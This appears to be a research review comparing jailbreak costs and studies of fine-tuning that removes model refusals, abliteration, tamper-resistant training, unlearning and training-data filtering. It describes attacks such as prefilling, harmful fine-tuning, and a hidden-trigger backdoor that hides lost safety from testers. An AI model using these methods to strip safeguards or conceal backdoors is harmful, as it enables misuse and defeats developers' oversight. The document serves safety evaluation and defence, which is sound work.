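A pass or fail result depends on how hard the testers tried. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed FAR.AI's test, while every system that AISI had examined by December 2025 failed under expert attack. An estimate of the effort needed to break a model can distinguish one that takes ten minutes from one that takes seven hours. Such an estimate is better for comparing safeguards, provided the testers state which attacks, tools and skills they assumed. A pass or fail test is still useful as a minimum requirement, which is how FAR.AI uses its standard.

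The cost of an attack can also be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled, took over a simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and the testers had turned off some Windows defenses, so a real attack could cost much more.

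FAR.AI did not test this model, but its prices give a sense of scale. A $58 jailbreak would add about a third to the cost of a $168 attack. A $14,200 jailbreak would cost about 85 times as much as the attack, which might deter someone with a single target. But if it worked against 100 targets, it would add only $142 to the cost of each attack.

How long a jailbreak keeps working therefore matters as much as the cost of finding it. If the developer detects and blocks it after one use, the attacker has to find another. Anthropic said in a May 2025 report on its safeguards that it had developed several ways to respond quickly to new jailbreaks. The cost figures from AISI and FAR.AI don't account for quick blocking, so they may understate the protection a closely monitored service provides.

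They may also overstate the protection for society as a whole, because an attacker can choose the weakest model that is capable enough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives FAR.AI's estimate that a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks costs $24. Making Claude more expensive to jailbreak does little to stop an attacker who can get equally useful help from Grok, or from an open-weight model with no outer filters. It helps most when the best-protected models can do something that the others can't.

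It is difficult to compare how hard attacks are across studies because testers use different units and definitions of success. AISI counts expert hours, FAR.AI estimates dollars, and Anthropic counts vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

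The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating scale is an attempt to standardize part of this for cyberattacks. As Tom's Hardware explains, it gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three:

- Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools.
- Capability scope measures how many kinds of cyberattack it helps with.
- Ease of deployment measures how little skill and human guidance it needs.
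- Ease of discovery measures how easily an attacker could find it.

The first two scores measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. The capability gain score limits how much the other scores can change that rating. A cheap jailbreak that yields nothing new therefore gets a low rating, which the jailbreak's price alone would not show. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

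The scale rates individual jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how many others a model has or how hard the next one would be to find. The scores can also change quickly. A jailbreak that requires expensive computing to discover scores zero for ease of discovery, but that score rises to three if someone posts it online.

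## Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Someone who can fine-tune a model can remove most of its refusals once, and the model will then answer plainly worded harmful requests. A user who relies on a jailbreak has to get past the refusals again with every request.

### Why further training can undo refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in a set of examples more likely. It does this by reducing a loss, which adds up over all the examples:

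Loss = −Σ log P(answer | prompt)

The fine-tuning loss depends only on the probability that the model assigns to each example's answer, so training doesn't reward the model for keeping old behavior. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a chatbot on questions about deliveries. Two versions of the model that assign the same probabilities to the example answers have the same loss, even if one refuses to explain how to make a bomb and the other doesn't. If the examples are harmful requests paired with answers that comply, lowering the loss makes the model refuse such requests less often.

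*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning would eventually weaken refusals even if they depended on weights that the new task had no reason to change. In its mathematical analysis, the first updates may avoid those weights, but the curvature of the loss then steers training toward them. Under certain conditions, the damage to safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

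### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of training can remove refusals. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's paid service, the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

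| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama on ten took only five updates to its weights. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had generalized from ten harmful answers to complying with nearly any harmful request. Refusal training rarely generalizes that well to new ways of asking.

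The fine-tuned models could still do ordinary tasks, and they could write detailed harmful answers. Qi and colleagues did not assess whether those answers would have helped anyone cause harm, so the rates measure only the loss of refusals.

### Erosion that nobody intended

The same researchers also fine-tuned both models on public collections of ordinary instructions with no harmful content. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama's rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%, depending on the collection. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals on other subjects, so a company that rechecked only a few subjects could miss the problem.

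This erosion is an unintended side effect of training, which keeps changes that improve answers to ordinary questions even if they also weaken refusals. The experiments with harmful examples, by contrast, deliberately trained the model to give harmful answers. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker could also search for the harmless data that weakens refusals most, which would be optimizing against the safeguard even though every example would look innocent.

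*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger accidental losses in several families of models that had refused nearly every harmful request. Fine-tuning them on only 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate to as much as 85.7%. Similar training cut accuracy on science questions by only about 10%. The 85.7% is a worst case, and the models differ from those in the 2023 experiments, so it doesn't show that the problem has become worse.

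Guo and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the examples that pushed a model's weights most strongly against its safety training, the examples that did so least, and a random selection. All three sets did comparable damage to the model's refusals. Earlier researchers had suspected that a few unusual examples of the first kind cause most of the damage, but removing them from a harmless dataset probably isn't enough to protect the refusals.

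The models still seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues tracked signals for refusing and complying through the model's layers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the signal for refusing still rose, but the signal for complying rose in earlier layers and ended up stronger. Copying late-layer activity between the safe and damaged versions of a model showed that these layers control whether it refuses. Training on a few safety examples restored the refusals. Without retraining, starting the reply with a fixed refusal-like phrase halved the attack success rate.

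### Refusals that depend on the first few words

That last result fits an earlier explanation from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (word fragments) of a model's reply, which they call shallow safety alignment.

A safety-trained Llama 2 model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize." The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When researchers started its replies with various refusal phrases, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

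The researchers also measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models at each token of harmful answers. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. The prefill attack that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in FAR.AI's test also supplies the start of the reply.

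A simple product shows why training can stop at the opening:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of answer | first token)

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the harmful answer becomes impossible even if the second is still 1. Reinforcement learning then has little to correct, because the model almost never writes the later tokens that would be penalized.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples reverses safety training in the same place it acts, the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most because the model had assigned very low probabilities to the harmful openings, so those tokens contributed the most to the loss and received the strongest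 corrections.

The opening words of a reply may also explain why harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals. Llama had learned to start helpful replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in many training sets go straight to the answer. Fine-tuning strongly corrects the friendly opening, and the researchers suspect that this disturbs the refusal openings too. The timing supports this explanation. On two harmless tasks, the attack success rate reached 13.6% and 22.1% after ten updates, and only 14.9% and 25.5% after more than 600. The damage nearly stopped growing so early that it is hard to reconcile with a fourth-power law, although that law describes a loss rather than a success rate.

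Changes to a response's opening words only partly explain why fine-tuning removes refusals. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) found that harmful fine-tuning also makes a model worse at finishing a refusal that has already begun, so supplying a refusal phrase does not completely restore the old behavior.

### Two ways to protect refusals

Qi and colleagues tested two remedies for shallow alignment. One trains the model to recover from a bad start, using 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Ordinary safety training lacks such examples partly because people are unlikely to write text this incoherent. After the recovery training, starting the model's reply with five harmful tokens led to a harmful reply 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and the model remained nearly as useful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from another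 training method, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training.

The other remedy changes fine-tuning itself, so that it resists altering the first five tokens. It gives each token in the training examples a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + (P_new / P_old)^β)

P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the original and the current model assign to the token, and β sets the strength of the resistance. The weight starts at 1. If training has made a token ten times as likely, the weight falls to about 0.02 with the strong setting used for most of the opening, but only to 0.89 with the weak setting used for later tokens. Training therefore soon stops changing the opening but can still change the rest of the reply.

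This table shows the attack success rate on Llama after further fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | No protection | Recovery training beforehand | Protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% |
| Harmless summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Harmless database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

Recovery training nearly eliminated the accidental loss of refusals during fine-tuning, but people could still remove them deliberately. Protecting the opening tokens of responses worked against both, though it slightly reduced performance on some tasks. Applying strong protection to every token also kept the model safe, but the model then solved only 2.1% of a set of math problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

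A much simpler change, starting training with smaller updates, prevented most of the accidental damage. It reduced the success rate after fine-tuning on summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate was still 89.4%. The precaution takes almost no effort and helps a company that wants to keep its model's refusals, but it does not stop an attacker.

A training loss that protects the opening of a response works only if whoever trains the model uses it, and someone who holds the weights can choose the ordinary loss instead. This protection may also fail against attackers who adapt. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) found that having a safe model write the first tokens consistently blocks a common group of attacks that use harmless data, but it also introduced an attack that does not depend on changing the opening.

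### TamperBench

These experiments are hard to compare because they used different models, tests and training choices. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model with extra training meant to make their safeguards survive tampering.

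The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data and six on harmful data. The ninth alters the model's internal computations as it runs, without changing the weights.

The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each reply from 0 to 1 for whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A model's score of 0.8 is an average across its replies and doesn't mean it answered 80% of requests. They measured retained ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For each pairing of a model and a method, they ran 40 trials with varied training choices and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its original accuracy.

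The accuracy limit keeps the benchmark from counting broken models as dangerous. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59%.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harm under at least one kind of tampering. The most effective method, which combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak that exploits competing objectives, averaged 0.84 and did the most damage to 14 of the models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker gained little from the more elaborate method.

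No family of models was clearly the most resistant. In the Qwen3 family, models trained further after pretraining ended up slightly less harmful than the base models. In the Llama 3 family they ended up more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers, not because they refused less. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it had less protection to lose. The best of the specially protected models had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but it lost more than half the accuracy.

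The larger model Hossain and colleagues tested was no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on harmful examples, and it scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

The benchmark also confirms that deliberate tampering does more damage than accidents. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. The 0.35 probably overstates the damage from a typical accident, because the researchers kept the most harmful of their trials, whereas a company would keep the one that performed best on its task.

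Larger models cost more to retrain, but the price is still low. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers who evaluated Kimi K2.5 in April 2026, when it was the strongest open-weight language model, needed less than $500 of computing power to remove its refusals by fine-tuning. FAR.AI estimates that jailbreaking either of the two best-protected closed models costs far more, and no developer can block the retrained copy of Kimi.

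### What a fine-tuning service can do

A company that fine-tunes closed models for its customers can screen the training examples, add refusals to them, protect the opening words of the model's responses, and test the finished model before the customer can use it.

In 2023, OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data did not catch the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. The researchers also tested three publicly available moderation tools on 100 harmful requests and their answers, and the tools flagged between 4% and 27% of them. GPT-4 flagged all 100, which suggests that better screening was already possible. But the researchers also wrote ten examples with no explicitly harmful content, which passed every check, including GPT-4's. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Screening also requires the company to inspect its customers' data, which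 may be private.

Adding refusals to the training data helped but did not restore the original safety. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 1.8% before fine-tuning, 91.8% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and 23.0% when the data also included 100 refusals.

Testing a model after fine-tuning catches accidental loss of refusals, but an attacker can hide the damage. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 63.3% of test requests when a hidden trigger was present but only 4.2% without it, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have considered the model nearly safe.

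If all these checks fail, the company can still filter the model's output, close the customer's account, withdraw the model or stop offering fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026 and will accept no new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. The change removes one route to the attack that Qi and colleagues demonstrated, but OpenAI gives no safety reason for it. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer guessed that the aim was to save money.

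### The dispute over open weights

People who want to restrict the release of powerful open-weight models argue that once the weights are released, nobody can recall the copies, so the safeguards remain removable for good. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails in its pilot test of "abliterated" models, which are copies altered to remove refusals. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of "uncensored" or abliterated versions are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An attacker who downloads one doesn't need to know how to fine-tune.

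In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) replies that restricting the release of models doesn't address the real weakness, which is access to fine-tuning. Most commercial providers offer fine-tuning, and the 2023 experiments removed refusals from a closed model as well as an open one. Restrictions could also push people toward unmonitored channels and make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies, because many of those countries can't train advanced models themselves but can adapt ones that others release.

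The evidence supports Gomes on the shared weakness. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its refusals than Llama did. But the risks aren't equal, because a closed provider can use the defenses that failed only partly in 2023, improve them, or end the service, as OpenAI is doing. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results are also weak evidence of how well providers protect fine-tuning today. For open weights, TamperBench recently found no model whose refusals survived.

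The argument about unmonitored channels has weaker support. Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but not how much harmful use would move elsewhere if fewer companies released weights.

Gomes also identifies a gap in European rules that exists whichever side is right. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computing power to count as significant. Gomes proposes that AI chips record training runs. They would have to record very small runs, since five updates were enough to remove half of Llama's refusals. The system would also miss chips that people already own.

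Removing refusals also matters less if the original model rarely refuses. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with its weights due by July 27, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. An attacker who wants that kind of help may have no refusals to remove.

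The case for withholding a model's weights therefore depends on what it can do that freely available models can't. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never fully succeeded on a set of 41 difficult browser-hacking tasks, while the most capable comparison models succeeded on 20 on average. But Import AI (2026) quotes AISI's estimate that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer that withholds its weights can expect to delay unrestricted access to similar abilities by only a few months, unless its competitors, including those in other countries, also withhold theirs.

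## Attempts to make safeguards survive retraining

A developer that releases a model's weights can't stop people from retraining it, but it can try to make the retraining less useful. Researchers have tried three main ways of doing this: training the model against simulated attacks, removing dangerous knowledge after training, and filtering the training data so that the model never learns it.

Many of the tests use WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for dangerous details directly. Each has four answers, so a model would score about 25% by guessing. If a safeguard has survived retraining, the model's score should stay near 25%.

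### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial training to attacks on a model's weights. They call the method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In the version meant to restrict weapons knowledge, this first safeguard scrambles the model's internal representations of text on dangerous subjects. Training then repeats the following steps 750 times:

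1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 updates, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the dangerous ability the copy has regained.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would regain less.
4. In the same adjustment, penalize changes in how the original model handles harmless text.

The objective has two levels, because the developer is choosing weights that an attacker will then change:

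minimize over θ: λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the weights the developer will release, attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low when the attacked model is still safe. The retain loss, L_retain, is low when the released model still works normally on harmless text. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these goals, and the researchers used 4 and 1 for weapons knowledge. The developer is looking for a useful model that an attacker can't easily make dangerous.

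TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because it is impractical to calculate exactly how a small change in the starting weights would affect the end of a 64-step attack. It computes the correction that would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original.

When the researchers trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell again. They got better results by making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next token of dangerous text.

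They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. A step is one update to the weights. RMU and LLMU are older methods for removing knowledge. The table gives scores for the biosecurity part of the test:

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
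| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 57.7% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 58.2% |
| TAR | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |

Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that attackers could not remove the TAR safeguard even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. They acknowledged two exceptions among the 28 attacks. Both used LoRA, a common method that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one.

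### Repeating the same attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Using the original code, they ran three of the original attacks five times each, shuffling the training examples differently each time. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. In the retest, the best of the five runs for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model.

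The original scores were within the range of the new ones, so the first experiment's measurements were correct. But an attacker can keep the best of several runs, so a single run can understate the risk.

The researchers then investigated why some runs failed. In the first few steps, the TAR model produced extremely large gradients, probably causing oversized updates that broke the model before it could relearn anything. A more gradual start to training prevented this, and the attack then succeeded consistently. TAR's protection seems to have come partly from this instability, which resembles the early jump in loss that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid.

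Averaging the 28 attacks also made TAR look stronger. Twenty of them were variations of one method on one dataset, and only two used LoRA. If the two LoRA attacks raised a model to 70% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be about 28%. That would look like success, even though an attacker using LoRA could recover nearly all of the lost capability.

TAR's side effects were larger than the first tests had shown. The protected model scored 4.8% on a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 74.4% for the original, and 21.1% on a programming test, compared with 54.7%. It often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with harmful requests on general subjects (32.2% of one set, up from 22.2%), possibly because the new training had worn away some of the old refusals.

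Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into noise. Its creators had reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues randomized the order, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an unprotected one at two of the training settings.

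Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a broader retest, using the TamperBench benchmark to test seven defenses on three models of about 8 billion parameters each. No defense withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced the average harm score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

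Some defenses helped against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful. They adjusted the settings of a defense called Booster to resist that attack, which lowered the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version they tried still scored at least 0.82. Such a defense is therefore more useful against accidental damage than against deliberate tampering.

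### Attacks without retraining

TAR prepares a model for one type of attack, but an attacker can choose another. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR with attacks that involve no retraining. Their main method was abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity most closely associated with refusing and edits the model's weights to suppress it.

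SEAM is a "self-destructive" defense that arranges a model's weights so that training it to give better harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. Someone who fine-tunes it on harmful data should therefore end up with a useless model, but this can't deter an attacker who doesn't fine-tune.

The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a share of harmful requests, before and after abliteration:

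| Set of requests | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

For these rates, Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success for the attacker if any version complied. With a single version chosen in advance, the success rate on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

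TAR's apparent advantage is uncertain. In another experiment in the paper, with the same model and requests, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. Kuo and colleagues also trained their TAR models differently from the original ones. They trained them to protect refusals rather than to restrict weapons knowledge, and used simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. The results are therefore strong evidence against SEAM, but little evidence about how well TAR restricts weapons knowledge.

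Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the training. On its own, this reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but left the rate for fine-tuning attacks at about 77%. When it was combined with TAR, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning attacks 43%, so both still worked often.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete definition of tamper resistance. People who run their own copy of a model can also manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it.

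### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Abliteration works because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals finds nothing useful.

*K-Bench* (2026) divides unlearning methods into those that change the model's weights and those that intervene only while the model runs, for example by altering the input or the model's internal activity. The second group, like a filter placed around the model, offers little protection once the weights are public.

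A simple way to change the weights is to reverse ordinary training on a "forget set" of unwanted text while continuing it on a "retain set" of text the model should still handle well:

Loss = L_retain − L_forget

Lowering this loss makes the model better at predicting the retain set and worse at predicting the forget set. Other methods train the model to say it doesn't know, or scramble its representations of the forget set, as RMU does. Developers usually check the result by asking the model questions about the forbidden subject. As *K-Bench* points out, this assumes that the answers are a good enough guide to how much knowledge of the subject remains in the model.

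If a model answers a question wrongly after unlearning, it may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped producing it when asked. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish the two. They fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have unlearned, then tested it on the others, which could not be inferred from the facts used in training.

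This retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning on facts that the retraining data didn't contain. Unlearning must therefore have left most of those facts in the weights.

The usual attack on a knowledge safeguard fine-tunes a model on text about the forbidden subject, so a higher score afterward could come from old knowledge or from facts the model has just learned. Deeb and Roger's design largely rules out new learning. They also found that the effectiveness of unlearning depends on how the model learned the facts. Some researchers test unlearning on facts they taught the model by fine-tuning. Such tests may exaggerate how well a method works on facts learned in pretraining, which is where a model would pick up most of its dangerous knowledge.

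Qi and colleagues found the same problem in TAR. When they fine-tuned the protected model on its own retain set, which should not have contained the restricted knowledge, its score on biosecurity questions largely recovered. RepNoise models began answering harmful questions again after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. The researchers therefore advise against calling such methods "forgetting" or "unlearning."

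Even tests for hazardous knowledge can give misleading results. An early public version of the TAR model scored about 25% on biosecurity in the standard test. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format and graded the full written answers, it scored above 45% without any retraining. TAR's developers had meanwhile found that biology text had contaminated the retain set. The version they released after removing that text no longer had this weakness, but it gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions more often than the other versions did.

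### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from ever learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data.

A large training collection has hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers and other documents on the unwanted subjects. More than 90% of documents passed this stage, and a small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

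They also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. It discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage, including some harmless science.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. A program that always chose the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original biosecurity questions, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version of the test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

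On the harder version, the filtered models scored near chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, Circuit Breakers, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues later broke, lowered the score more than filtering did. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

The models differed more under retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on weapons-related biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not change the filtered models' biosecurity scores.

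Filtering worked less well against one attack that manipulated the models' internal activity. The attack raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version, so the researchers suspect that the models learned tricks for choosing answers rather than gaining knowledge.

### Why filtering lasted longer

Retraining a model after unlearning mostly restores access to knowledge that is still in its weights. A small amount of training can do this, even on unrelated text. A model whose training data was filtered to exclude that knowledge doesn't have it in its weights, so an attacker has to teach it the missing facts. Encyclopedia text can't do that because it mostly doesn't contain them.

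This explanation fits Deeb and Roger's results and the recovery of TAR and RepNoise on harmless data. It also implies that filtering should eventually fail, because a model that learned biology from text once can learn it again. The attack used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so an attacker may be able to train for far more than 10,000 steps.

Filtering has also had less independent testing than TAR. O'Brien and colleagues, who built the filtered models, chose the attacks on them, and Hossain and colleagues left this kind of safeguard out of their experiments. O'Brien and colleagues did run more fine-tuning steps than the earlier studies they compared, and they state that other attacks might work better. But TAR also held up in its creators' tests, and it failed when another team changed a few details of those tests.

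The filtered models were small and not very capable by the standards of 2025. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original biosecurity test. The experiments don't test whether a more capable model could work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which no filter could remove without making the model useless to biologists.

### What filtering does not stop

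A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An attacker could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine.

The researchers reply that a person with such a search engine could read the source directly, so the model would add little. This is reasonable for the questions they used, which they designed so that a nonexpert could answer them from the abstract. It applies less well to technical papers that a nonexpert can't follow, because a capable model might help by explaining them.

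Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at answering questions from an abstract the attacker supplied, so the two safeguards covered different weaknesses. But no combination of defenses worked when the attacker fine-tuned the model before supplying the abstract.

The filtered model's ability to use information supplied to it can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could give vetted biologists a version connected to a database of sensitive research, and give other users the filtered model without the database.

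Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers think this is because insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare facts, whereas detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data. If they are right, a developer can use filtering to limit what a model knows about pathogens but not to make it refuse reliably.

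The researchers also tried to go further than filtering by training models on false information about dangerous biology. This gave no clear additional benefit, and it often raised the models' scores on the biosecurity questions. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### "Cannot be undone" and "costs more to undo"

None of these experiments shows that a safeguard can't be undone. Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who could use a large fraction of the original training budget, because those attackers could train their own unprotected model. Their claim, like the one for filtering, is about how much retraining an attacker would need to undo the safeguard.

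Qi and colleagues compare this kind of claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Someone may still open the safe eventually, but a buyer knows what it has been tested against. A safeguard for an open-weight model could have a similar rating, specifying the methods, number of steps and data available to the attacker.

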